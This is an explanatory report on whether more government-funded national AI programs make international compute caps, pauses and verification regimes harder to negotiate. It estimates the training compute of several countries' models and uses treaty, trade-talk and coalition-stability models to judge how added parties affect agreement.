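# Do more national frontier AI programs make international agreements harder to reach?

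## What agreements on AI are proposed, and whose consent do they need?

An international agreement on AI is a commitment between governments about how people may build, test or use AI systems. Most commitments so far deal with use or with sharing information. Some proposals would limit development itself, by having governments stop companies on their territory from training models above a certain size or let outsiders check what those companies do. Developers in the United States and China build most of the strongest models, so people naturally pictured such a deal as one between those two governments, but many other governments now pay for their own models.

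Officials often call this "sovereign AI". A sovereign AI program is a government-funded or government-directed effort to build AI models under national control. Motives include supporting local languages, industrial policy, and worry about losing access to foreign models. The programs also vary in ambition, and they need not produce a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose model at or near the best capability available at the time.

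That definition changes as the technology advances, so lawmakers who want a fixed threshold tend to count the arithmetic operations (FLOPs) used to train a model. California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 transparency law, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) used the same threshold in a survey of national rules. By outside estimates, the French company Mistral AI and the Canadian company Cohere both fell below it.

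"Middle power" is a looser term, and scholars of international relations have never agreed on what it means. Schwab and colleagues apply it to jurisdictions that host no frontier developer but still have weight through their markets, regional influence or rule-making, including Kenya and Nigeria. By that definition, a country stops being a middle power once its program reaches the frontier, which makes the term awkward for studying how reaching the frontier affects diplomacy. It is more useful here to define a middle power as a state with real economic and technical weight, other than the United States and China.

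### Three kinds of agreement

A compute cap is an agreed limit on the computing power ("compute") that a developer uses for one training run, or that a party holds in total. For example, the parties might promise that nobody on their territory will use more than 10^26 floating-point operations in a single run. A cap on holdings would count chips instead, usually in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 processors that would do the same work. Compute appeals to drafters because chips are physical objects and big runs need many of them at once, whereas nobody can measure a model's abilities before it exists. But training methods improve, so a developer can get a stronger model from the same number of operations a year later, and a cap becomes less restrictive unless the parties revise it.

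A pause is an agreed halt to training models beyond a stated scale or capability. The best-known proposal for one is the open letter that the Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit, published in March 2023. Its signatories asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. No pause followed. In practice, a pause resembles a cap at today's level with a date or condition for lifting it, and much of the argument would be over that condition.

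A verification regime is the set of inspections, records and technical measures that parties use to check each other's compliance. For example, each party could declare every data center above a certain size, and inspectors from the other parties could visit and compare the chips there with the declared list. Verification limits nothing by itself, but it matters because a government that suspects its rival of cheating will not hold back its own companies for long, and it is easy to suspect cheating when software is involved.

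### Who has to agree

Under international law, a treaty binds only the states that accept it. A cap that binds France therefore needs French consent, but the United States and China could bind themselves without it. Drafters can also list states that must ratify before the treaty takes effect for anyone, which lets any state on the list block the treaty by not ratifying.

A state with no legal role in an agreement can still defeat it. Suppose two governments agree to cap AI training, and a third that is outside the agreement has the chips and engineers to train above the cap. Talent and investment may move there. The first two may also decide that restraint is pointless while the third continues, or they may foresee this and never sign. The third state can therefore prevent a deal without training above the cap, if it is able to and the others fear that it will.

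Most states are in neither position but are still affected, because models trained abroad reach their citizens. Each has to govern models "built elsewhere, by companies it cannot license or tax", as Schwab and colleagues put it. It may be fairer to include these states, but if one refused, the others could still go ahead.

A state is a "necessary party" to an agreement if its refusal to join would stop the others from agreeing or allow it to defeat the agreement's purpose from outside. A state is not a necessary party merely because the agreement cannot bind it without its signature.

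Whether a state is a necessary party depends on the agreement as much as on the state. A country whose developers train at a hundredth of the proposed cap can carry on as before, so its signature isn't needed this year. If the cap were a hundred times lower, the same country, with the same program, might be able to defeat the agreement by staying out. A country can also matter without any AI program. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department moved to restrict Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centers, where Chinese firms can rent computing power, according to a Reuters story in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A state that hosts such data centers could undermine a cap by renting them to anyone who asks. So the number of sovereign AI programs and the number of necessary parties can each rise without the other.

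### What "harder to reach" can mean

People who say that new programs make agreement harder may have any of these in mind:

- Less likely: the chance that the parties conclude any deal at all goes down.
- Slower. Delay costs more in AI than in most fields. The United Nations' scientific panel on AI put the doubling time for the software tasks that AI agents can handle at roughly four to seven months. If that held, two extra years of talks would mean between three and six doublings, or agents with something like 11 to 64 times the capacity they had when the talks began.
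- Shallower: the parties sign, but the commitments ask little of them. A cap so high that no developer was going to exceed it would be an extreme case.
- Narrower, with fewer states inside.
- Less durable, because members leave or because an outsider catches up.

The speed, strictness and durability of an agreement can conflict. The United States and China might agree on a cap quickly, but the agreement might collapse three years later when a laboratory in a third country exceeds the cap. Including that country from the start might take another year of talks and require a somewhat higher cap, but produce an agreement that lasts. Much of the disagreement about national AI programs could come from people using different criteria to judge whether they make agreements harder to reach.

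Of the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues examined, sixteen had provisions in at least three of four areas (risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting), but only 22% of all the provisions were in binding law. These are domestic rules that governments did not negotiate with one another, so they cannot show what a treaty would look like. They do suggest that it is much easier to get governments to address the same subjects than to get them to impose duties.

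### Where things stood in early December 2026

Compute remains very concentrated. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites the UN panel's estimate that the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China roughly 15%, which leaves about a tenth for everyone else. This is decent evidence that, for now, two countries matter far more than the rest to a cap near the frontier. It is weaker evidence about lower caps, because the estimate leaves out smaller machines and a cap is an absolute number, so a state with 1% of a very large total could still have enough chips to exceed it.

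China and the United States held their first AI dialogue during the September round of economic and trade talks in the United States, according to China's commerce ministry, quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, President Xi Jinping visited Washington, and both governments announced a standing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a bilateral channel for communicating about AI incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), an Associated Press report, said the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though some experts thought the steps toward cooperation were important.

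The two announcements, both quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), differ in small ways. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, and promised the next exchange "by November 2026". China's State Council called them the AI Dialogue and promised the exchange "in November 2026". More importantly, neither government has publicly explained how the incident channel will work. Stan (2026) pointed out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House had not defined an incident. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that officials still had not explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

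Chinese officials apparently hoped that the November round would fill some of these gaps. Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, spoke to people close to the Chinese negotiators for *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the November US-China AI dialogue will discuss"), which listed three likely topics: a shared grading of AI risks; rules on which incidents to report, how fast, and the consequences of failing to report; and a wider framework in which more countries have a voice. American expectations were more modest. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who has led on the issue for Washington, said in a speech on 10 November that the two sides would discuss testing advanced models before release and keeping human judgment in command, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. Trump had said in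 September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the US lead.

It is not publicly clear whether the round took place or what came of it. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri's Caixin opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("What the US-China AI dialogue should discuss next") still described it as scheduled for that month. Bessent had said that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, so the summit may have taken over some of the round's work.

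Trump and Xi met on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and called this one of the main achievements of the trip. In AsiaOne's quotes from the interview, he spoke first of "any military decisions" and then of "major" military actions and operations, which covers much less. According to a Caixin headline about the same meeting, Xi called on both countries to keep AI under human control at all times; the headline does not mention the military. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side had explained how the pledge would work. The pledge is best read as a statement of shared principle, known mainly through one participant's account.

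None of this limits how anyone develops AI. ChinaTechNews's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) describes the dialogue as carrying no commitment to slow development, and no compute cap, pause or verification regime for frontier models is in force between any states. The nearest legal instruments are the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, a 2024 treaty on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and the European Union's binding rules for developers of general-purpose models. The EU rules are conditions for doing business in Europe and don't limit training. Schwab and colleagues found no binding duty on developers to evaluate their models in any of the other jurisdictions they surveyed. Even domestic policy is voluntary in the United States, where Trump's executive order of June 2026 invites developers to give the government up to 30 days' access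 to a model before release and, as Tanner and colleagues note, rules out mandatory licensing.

The two governments also disagree about where any wider agreement should come from. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, wrote after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". On 28 September a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said Beijing would keep talking to Washington but wanted the UN as the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Other countries, with or without programs, can take part in a UN process but not in a bilateral one.

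### The two claims

One view is that every serious sovereign AI program adds a government with an AI industry to protect. Before the program, that government mainly wanted to be safe from other countries' models. Afterwards it has spent public money and has a company and a workforce to defend, and perhaps a military that relies on both. A cap would keep it behind the leaders, so it has reason to refuse or to demand concessions. Other governments have reason to take a refusal seriously because the program would continue. The United States and China have not agreed on a binding limit even between themselves, and each additional state that could break one gives both another reason to wait.

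The same failure can also be used to argue that more national programs would help. If two governments with about nine-tenths of the large-scale compute cannot agree, the obstacle is their distrust of each other rather than the number of parties. Each would distrust tests, drafts and inspectors that the other supplied, so somebody else has to supply them, and a country that only buys AI from abroad will struggle to do this well. A country with its own laboratory has people who have run large training jobs and know what a developer could hide. It also gives something up when it signs, so it is harder to dismiss as a laggard trying to slow the leaders. While its models stay well below the frontier, it can contribute this expertise to a frontier-level cap without being able to veto it.

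Schwab and colleagues partly support the second view. They think middle powers acting individually cannot write treaties that constrain frontier laboratories, but can build the operational machinery around such treaties. However, they are discussing countries with no frontier developer, which leaves open how much a national laboratory would add.

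## How many national AI programs would a compute limit bind?

A compute cap of 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's law, would probably not bind any program outside the United States and China today. A cap of 10^24 would bind programs in at least six other countries. Some of these figures are well supported, but others are close to guesses.

### Estimating a training run

Developers rarely publish the compute behind their models, but many publish the size of the model and the amount of text it trained on. Those two numbers are enough for a rough estimate:

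training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the word fragments it reads. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Predicting the next token takes about two, one multiplication and one addition. Working backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change takes roughly twice as many, so about four more.

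Switzerland's Apertus is a good test case because its developers published nearly everything about it. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) describes it as a collaboration between the universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. The larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so its training took an estimated 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations.

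*Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) gives the same number of parameters and tokens but reports 6.74 × 10^24 operations, about 7% more. That figure comes from a short script that adds up the work in each part of the model. The shortcut ignores attention, the step that compares each token with the others in the same passage, and this accounts for most of the difference. An error of 7% hardly matters when the thresholds are ten times apart.

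Other errors do matter, such as counting all the parameters of a "mixture of experts". Many recent models have this design, in which only some of the parameters work on any given token, so the formula needs the number of active parameters. SK Telecom's A.X K1, a South Korean model, has 519 billion parameters, of which about 33 billion are active, and it was trained on about 10 trillion tokens. The active count gives 2 × 10^24 operations. Using all 519 billion would give 3 × 10^25, which would wrongly put South Korea above a threshold set between the two figures. The formula also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for success. That stage can now be a big share of the total, so the estimates below are closer to minimums.

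### The programs in late 2026

Most of these figures come from developers' own descriptions of models released by early 2026. Any of these countries could have trained a larger model since.

**France.** Mistral AI is a private company funded mostly by private investors. The French state holds a small stake through its investment bank, Bpifrance, and promotes Mistral as a national champion. Mistral Large 3, released in December 2025, has 675 billion parameters, 41 billion of them active. Mistral didn't publish the number of training tokens, but it said it used 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips. A chip of that class performs at most about 10^15 operations per second, and perhaps a third of that in a real training run. At that rate, each chip performs about 3 × 10^19 operations a day, and 3,000 of them would need nearly four months to reach 10^25. Outside estimates for an older model, Mistral Large 2,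 are around 2 × 10^25, which makes France the country on this list most likely to have passed 10^25.

**Canada.** Cohere is also private, though Ottawa committed up to C$240 million in 2024 toward its computing costs. Its Command A model (2025) has 111 billion parameters, but its training token count is unpublished. Training would have passed 10^24 operations after 1.5 trillion tokens, very few for a model of that size, and 10^25 after 15 trillion, the number Apertus used. Reaching 10^26 would have taken an implausible 150 trillion.

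South Korea's science ministry chose five teams in August 2025 and gave them chips and data. It eliminates the weaker teams in rounds. A.X K1 was the largest of the five teams' first models.

Japan's government pays for computing time for several developers. The National Institute of Informatics used some of it to train LLM-jp-3, a model with 172 billion parameters, on 2.1 trillion tokens, which took about 2.2 × 10^24 operations.

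**India.** The government's IndiaAI Mission supplied the start-up Sarvam AI with 4,096 Nvidia H100 chips. Sarvam's 105-billion-parameter model uses only about 10 billion parameters for each token, so training it on 12 trillion tokens would have taken roughly 7 × 10^23 operations. Reinforcement learning might have pushed the total past 10^24.

**United Arab Emirates.** The Technology Innovation Institute, which the Abu Dhabi government funds, released Falcon 180B in 2023. Training the model on 3.5 trillion tokens took an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 floating-point operations. The country has since begun building far larger data centers, partly for American companies.

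**The European Union.** The EU and its member states jointly pay for supercomputers, and researchers can apply for time on them. A European team used the one in Barcelona to train EuroLLM-22B on about 4 trillion tokens, which took about 5 × 10^23 operations. The largest machine, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips, so these supercomputers could support much bigger runs.

It is getting harder to say which country a model belongs to. According to Telecompaper's *Cohere teams up with Humain to deliver sovereign AI in Middle East*, Cohere and the Saudi company Humain are planning dedicated infrastructure for the next generation of frontier models, which they expect to go live by late 2027. Mistral announced in August 2026 that it would also develop advanced models with Humain. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026) would assign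 such a model to the country of its main organization, while a chart by Dror Poleg divides a multinational model's compute equally among the countries involved. A treaty would probably assign responsibility by territory, because governments can inspect and shut down infrastructure on their own soil. If Cohere trains in Saudi Arabia, Saudi Arabia would need to sign as well as Canada, or even instead of it.

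### Counting countries at each threshold

The lowest limits in a detailed proposal come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit that considers superintelligence an extinction risk. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs would need neither. The proposal would also track chips and restrict research.

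They set the ban this low because nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous abilities, and they think setting it too high would be far worse than setting it too low. They also wanted the limit to be near existing models. By the estimates they use, training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations and training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24, so both are just over the limit.

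The table applies three thresholds to the programs above. "Uncertain" means that a run of that size is plausible, given the country's chips or a missing token count, but no published figure confirms it.

| Program | Largest run with a usable estimate | Above 10^24 | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France (Mistral) | about 2 × 10^25 | Yes | Probably | None known |
| Canada (Cohere) | unpublished | Yes | Uncertain | None known |
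| Switzerland (Apertus) | 6.7 × 10^24 | Yes | None known | None known |
| United Arab Emirates (Falcon) | 3.8 × 10^24 | Yes | Uncertain | None known |
| Japan (LLM-jp) | 2.2 × 10^24 | Yes | Uncertain | None known |
| South Korea (A.X K1) | 2 × 10^24 | Yes | Uncertain | None known |
| India (Sarvam) | 7 × 10^23 | Uncertain | None known | None known |
| EU shared sites (EuroLLM) | 5 × 10^23 | Uncertain | None known | None known |
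| **Countries, without the EU row** | | **6, perhaps 7** | **1, perhaps 5** | **0** |

With the United States and China added, a cap would constrain eight or nine countries at 10^24, three to seven at 10^25, and two at 10^26. Including China at 10^26 is partly an assumption, because its developers seldom publish how much compute their largest models used.

MIRI's monitoring rule would also cover every program in the table, including those that escape the ban, and a lot of work that nobody calls a national program. The smaller Apertus model, with 8 billion parameters, took about 7 × 10^23 operations to train. Our World in Data puts the cost of a run at 10^23 operations in the hundreds of thousands of dollars, which many universities could afford, and the monitoring threshold is a tenth of that size. It would make little sense for a treaty to count everyone above the threshold as a party with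 a veto.

### Why the count rises

National programs are growing, and that alone moves countries to the right in the table. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI models, forecasts about 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. The forecast counts models rather than countries, and a few American and Chinese companies could account for most of them. But if the forecast is roughly right, a run of 10^26 operations will be fairly ordinary by the end of the decade, and it would be surprising if no middle power had done one.

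Better algorithms matter at least as much. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability score. They then assumed that

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

where k is how much extra capability a developer gets from extra compute and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. They estimated k from three generations of Meta's LLaMA models, because the models within each generation shared a recipe and differed mainly in size. The average was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about six, every year.

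Estimates of algorithmic improvement are very uncertain. The LLaMA 2 models alone imply a factor of 4 and the LLaMA 3.1 models a factor of 20, and the full range runs from 1 (no improvement) to 50. The range is wide because the estimates depend on k. If extra compute improves performance only a little, better algorithms must explain more of the observed progress.

If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, the central figure, a capability that needs 10^26 operations today would need 10^25 in about 15 months and 10^24 in about 31 months. Drafters who wanted to keep that capability out of reach would have to lower the cap on the same schedule, and each reduction would bind more countries. According to the table, the cap would bind no country beyond the United States and China at first, then one to five others, then six or seven others. If the compute needed fell 50-fold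 a year, each tenfold step would take seven months. Drafters could also leave the cap alone, which would keep the list of parties short but let other countries reach the capability without exceeding the cap.

The same data suggest that more than half of the recent pace of progress could continue under a perfectly enforced freeze on the size of training runs. Ho and colleagues found that leading models gained about 0.55 points a year in total, and that better algorithms would still have added about 0.3 at constant compute, though the range is wide here too (0.1 to 0.5). Researchers also need chips to discover better algorithms, so a cap on total chip holdings would slow that work in a way that a cap on single runs would not.

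On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released this year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations. A Chinese report on the disclosure, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), adds that a developer with no limit on the speed of its research might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 operations in one run. If so, a cap at that level could fail to restrain any developer, even if all of them complied.

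Since June, Anthropic has asked for the legal threshold for large developers to be lowered to 10^25 FLOPs. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reported that its co-founder Sam McCandlish thinks the lower threshold would probably affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. That makes the request harder to dismiss as a way to burden competitors. The proposal concerns disclosure and safety duties and would not require anyone to stop training. But negotiators of a treaty that used the same number as a cap on training would have to deal with France, and possibly Canada, South Korea, Japan and the United Arab Emirates.

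Progress may also have sped up since Ho and colleagues collected their data. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) looked at OpenAI's figures on how well its models predict unseen code before any reinforcement learning. The prediction error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Larger runs could explain some of this, and 机器之心 notes that broader capability scores have not accelerated to match, so multiplying the six-fold figure by seven would be a mistake. The faster fall in error is still a reason to think that six is more likely too low than too high.

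Some efficiency gains may not reach small programs. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new methods help little or even hurt in small training runs and become useful only in large ones. In his hypothetical example, a technique improves efficiency by 10% at 10^20 operations and fourfold at 10^25. If that pattern is common, a cap at 10^24 would weaken more slowly than one at 10^26. Ho and colleagues assumed that the rate of efficiency improvement is the same at every scale because they lacked the data to test it.

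A limit on something other than compute would avoid the steady rise in the number of countries bound. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, the prediction error that Cotra and Denain studied. Only developers close to the frontier would reach such a limit, so it might involve only two countries for years. Kaplan objects that loss does not capture what reinforcement learning adds. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than its o3 but scores 137 against o3's 149 on a broad capability index, so a limit set between their losses would have stopped the weaker model and allowed the stronger one. A treaty limiting loss would also be harder to verify, because other governments can count chips but would have to rely on the laboratory's own measurements, or on inspectors inside it, to know the loss.

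### Which of these countries could defeat a limit?

A cap at 10^24 would bind Switzerland, because it could not train another model like Apertus, which it released in 2025. That doesn't mean Switzerland could wreck the agreement by refusing to sign, since the size of a training run is a poor guide to the threat it poses. Apertus took about 1.7 times as much compute as the estimate for DeepSeek-R1, which came close to the best American models when it appeared in January 2025. Apertus came out eight months later, and its developers compare it mainly with other open models. They also excluded a lot of training data on legal grounds and spread their effort over more than 1,800 languages, so they weren't trying to build the strongest model possible.

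A state outside a compute limit can defeat it only if it has enough chips for a forbidden training run and methods good enough to make the result worth worrying about.

Chips are the easier part at low thresholds. Using the same rough figure of 3 × 10^19 operations per chip per day, all of JUPITER could do 10^25 operations in two weeks and 10^26 in four to five months. Mistral's *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* sets out a plan for up to a gigawatt of capacity by 2030, enough to power roughly 700,000 H100s. Those chips could do 10^26 operations in under a week if Mistral stopped serving its customers. So several governments that have never trained above 10^25 could do so fairly quickly if they cared enough, and a count of past runs understates how many states could break a cap at 10^25 or 10^26.

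Developing the methods for an efficient training run is harder than doing the run. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning use so much of it. A leading laboratory's final run may use fewer than 10^26 operations, but the research that made the run so efficient used far more. A country with one large machine can have enough compute for the run but not for the research behind it, unless it gets the results from somebody else.

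Leading methods could spread through publication, hiring or theft. If efficiency kept improving sixfold a year, a run the size of Apertus, done two years from now with those methods, would match one of about 2.4 × 10^26 operations by today's standards. Commenters on the forum LessWrong saw this problem within hours of Anthropic's announcement. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) raises the concern that some proposed agreements would have laboratories share their algorithms openly, on the theory that inspectors would be watching every cluster big enough to use them. That theory fails if much smaller clusters are enough. Vladimir Nesov replied in the same thread that Anthropic had said "most" models, so its strongest could still have exceeded 10^26 operations. He guessed that a model as good as one of them would take about 10^26 even with the newest methods. Both comments are quick reactions from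 outsiders, but they raise the question of how much compute a dangerous model needs, and the answer decides which countries matter.

Scher and colleagues regard only the United States and China as essential from the start, but expect that a deal between the two without global enforcement would last only until the next closest developer caught up, "likely in a couple of years". On their view, the deal can begin without the other programs, but someone has to bring them in or hold them back before they catch up.

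The necessary parties to a cap at 10^26 are the United States and China now, and probably France, or any state that hosts enough chips, before 2030. At 10^25 the likely additions are the same few countries, since they have the chips and either a serious laboratory or a partnership with one. At 10^24 the treaty would bind eight or nine countries, but probably none of the six or seven middle powers among them could defeat it this year with its own methods. Lowering the limit a hundredfold therefore adds many more countries with something to lose than countries that could defeat the agreement. It also leaves less room for error, because at 10^24 a country could defeat the agreement with only a few thousand chips and someone else's methods.

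## Why might each added party make an agreement harder to reach?

A cap at 10^26 operations would bind two countries today, and a cap at 10^24 would bind eight or nine. Two governments have one relationship to manage, while nine have 36, because a group of n governments contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs. A group of n can also form 2^n − n − 1 coalitions of two or more members. For nine governments that is 502, and any coalition smaller than the full group could hold out together or go ahead without the rest.

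### The arithmetic of unanimity

Suppose an agreement needs every government's consent, and each government independently accepts a given text with probability 0.9. Two governments both accept with probability 0.9² = 81%. Ten all accept with probability 0.9^10 ≈ 35%.

Real governments don't decide independently. They see the same accidents and the same evidence about AI, and allies often follow each other. A simple way to allow for this is to assume that, with probability r, all the governments decide as one, and otherwise each decides alone. The chance that all n accept is then

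0.9r + (1 − r) × 0.9^n

and r is also the correlation between any two governments' decisions. The table uses r = 0.5.

| Governments | Pairs | Coalitions | All accept, independent | All accept, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 81% | 86% |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 73% | 81% |
| 7 | 21 | 120 | 48% | 69% |
| 10 | 45 | 1,013 | 35% | 62% |

Suppose each of ten governments would accept nine texts out of ten. If their decisions are perfectly correlated, the chance that all ten accept a given text is 90%, the same as for one government. But interests can also conflict, so that a term which wins over one government loses another. In the worst case, exactly one of the ten governments rejects each possible text, and the chance of unanimity is zero. With two governments, the chance is still 80% in the worst case. Adding parties therefore lowers the chance of agreement most when their objections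 differ. France, Canada, Japan and South Korea are all American allies with AI industries some way behind the leaders, and they might well accept or refuse the same things.

Some parties would also be harder to persuade than others. If the United States and China each had a 50% chance of accepting, and eight other governments each had a 95% chance, adding the eight would lower the chance of a deal from 25% to 17%. Most of the difficulty would still come from the United States and China.

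### How much longer do talks take?

Negotiators keep revising a text until every party accepts it, so an extra party may add months or require concessions without preventing a deal. Trade talks are the best place to measure the delay. *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?* (Moser and Rose, 2012) lists the rounds of global tariff talks since 1947. The first had 23 participants and took six months. The Uruguay Round, which ended in 1994, had 123 and took 91 months. The Doha Round began in 2001, grew to 153 participants, and was still going when the paper was written.

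The number of participants can't explain all of that. A round with 38 participants finished in seven months in 1951, and one with 26 took 22 months a decade later. The later rounds also covered many more subjects.

Moser and Rose therefore studied 88 regional trade agreements from 1988 to 2009, which took 28 months on average to negotiate. They estimated the rate at which open talks reach a deal, holding constant the members' income and openness to trade. Their coefficient on the logarithm of the number of partners is −0.642, so doubling the number of partners lowers the rate by about 36%, and going from two to nine lowers it by about 62%. Talks that span more than one region conclude at about half the rate of talks within one, and a cap at 10^24 would involve governments from North America, Europe, the Gulf and East Asia.

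This is good evidence that larger groups are slower. It doesn't show whether they fail more often, because the sample contains only agreements that governments eventually signed. It is also unclear whether each extra party slows talks or mainly the step from two to three does. Bilateral talks concluded at about 2.8 times the rate of the others, but when Moser and Rose put both the number of parties and whether talks were bilateral into one model, they could not confidently separate the two effects. A tariff deal that leaves out one country still lowers tariffs for the rest, so trade negotiators can drop a difficult party more easily than the drafters of a compute cap could.

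### Catching and punishing cheats

Governments have little reason to sign a treaty they expect to collapse. No world government enforces treaties, so parties mostly rely on reciprocity, with each keeping its promise as long as the others do. *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye, 1985) gives several reasons why reciprocity works less well in larger groups.

Each added party makes it harder to punish only the cheater. If the United States caught China training above a bilateral cap and resumed its own large runs, only China would suffer. In a group of nine, resuming would also hurt the seven governments that had complied, and they might resume as well. In Oye's example, any one of 20 prisoners can convict all the others by confessing. Answering one confession with another punishes everybody, so retaliation tends to spread the cheating.

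A larger group is also more likely to include a government that cares little about the future, can't tell cheating from compliance, or is too weak at home to respond to cheating. Gathering the necessary information also gets harder as the group grows. In the Cuban missile crisis, two governments had to find a common interest, and they did. Oye thinks it was far harder in 1914 even to identify which governments mattered and what each of them wanted.

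Oye also describes how governments can address this problem by writing down exactly what counts as cheating and punishing it jointly, so that only the cheat is penalized. During the Cold War, Japan and the NATO countries used a committee called CoCom to keep a common list of goods that none of them should sell to the Soviet Union. If a member sold something that was not on the list, the others had no cause to retaliate. But governments must already cooperate quite well to set up such a system.

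Another remedy is to negotiate in a smaller group. This usually reduces the gains, and those left out may try to undermine the deal. Whether a smaller group can work also depends on the subject. A country can open its market to one partner and keep it closed to everyone else, but an embargo on a critical technology can fail if one supplier stays outside. A limit on AI capabilities looks more like the embargo, at least where an outsider has the chips and methods to exceed it.

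In *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy*, Axelrod and Keohane (1985) accept that the number of players matters, but they also stress how issues are linked, which institutions host the talks and how leaders perceive one another. They consider perceptions "often decisive". On that view, nine governments that trust their inspectors could find it easier to agree than two that trust neither each other nor the inspectors.

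How much monitoring a party needs also depends on how close it is to the frontier. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. In the baseline, the follower would need 12 months of cheating to catch up with the paused leader. If it had as much compute as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The scenario is illustrative and has only two countries, so it doesn't measure what a third would add, but it suggests that a new program with few chips would need much less monitoring than one with many.

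### Why a stable treaty may have only three members

A government may also stay out openly, because it benefits from other countries' restraint whether or not it joins. In the early 1990s, the economist Scott Barrett and several others asked how large a treaty can be if every member must prefer staying to leaving. Harstad (2024), in *On International Cooperation*, sets out the simplest version of this problem for climate treaties, and the same reasoning applies to any restraint that benefits everyone.

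Let there be N identical states. Each chooses an amount of restraint q, and Q is the total. Each state's payoff is

bQ − cq²/2

where b is the value to each state of one unit of anybody's restraint, and c sets how quickly a state's own restraint becomes costly.

A state acting alone adds restraint until the next unit costs as much as it is worth to that state. At restraint level q, the next unit costs cq and is worth b, so the state chooses q = b/c. Each member of a coalition of k states counts the benefit to all k, so it chooses q = kb/c. Outsiders stay at b/c whatever the coalition does.

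Now compare staying with leaving, measuring payoffs in units of b²/c. A member of a coalition of k states gets

k²/2 + N − k

If it leaves, it saves most of the cost of its own restraint, but the k − 1 remaining members each do a little less. It then gets

(k − 1)² + N − k + 1/2

A member of a coalition of k states does at least as well by staying as by leaving when k² − 4k + 3 ≤ 0, or equivalently (k − 1)(k − 3) ≤ 0. So no coalition larger than three is stable. With ten states and a coalition of four, for example, each member gets 14 but could get 15.5 by leaving. In a coalition of three, staying and leaving both give 11.5.

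The condition no longer contains N, b or c, so the treaty has at most three members whether there are four states in the world or 200, and whether the danger is small or enormous. But as N grows, the treaty covers less of the problem. Three states can achieve everything that full cooperation would. With four states, a three-member treaty produces 63% of the restraint that full cooperation would, and with nine it produces 19%. In this model, the fourth serious program makes universal membership unattainable, and each later one reduces the share of the possible restraint that the treaty achieves.

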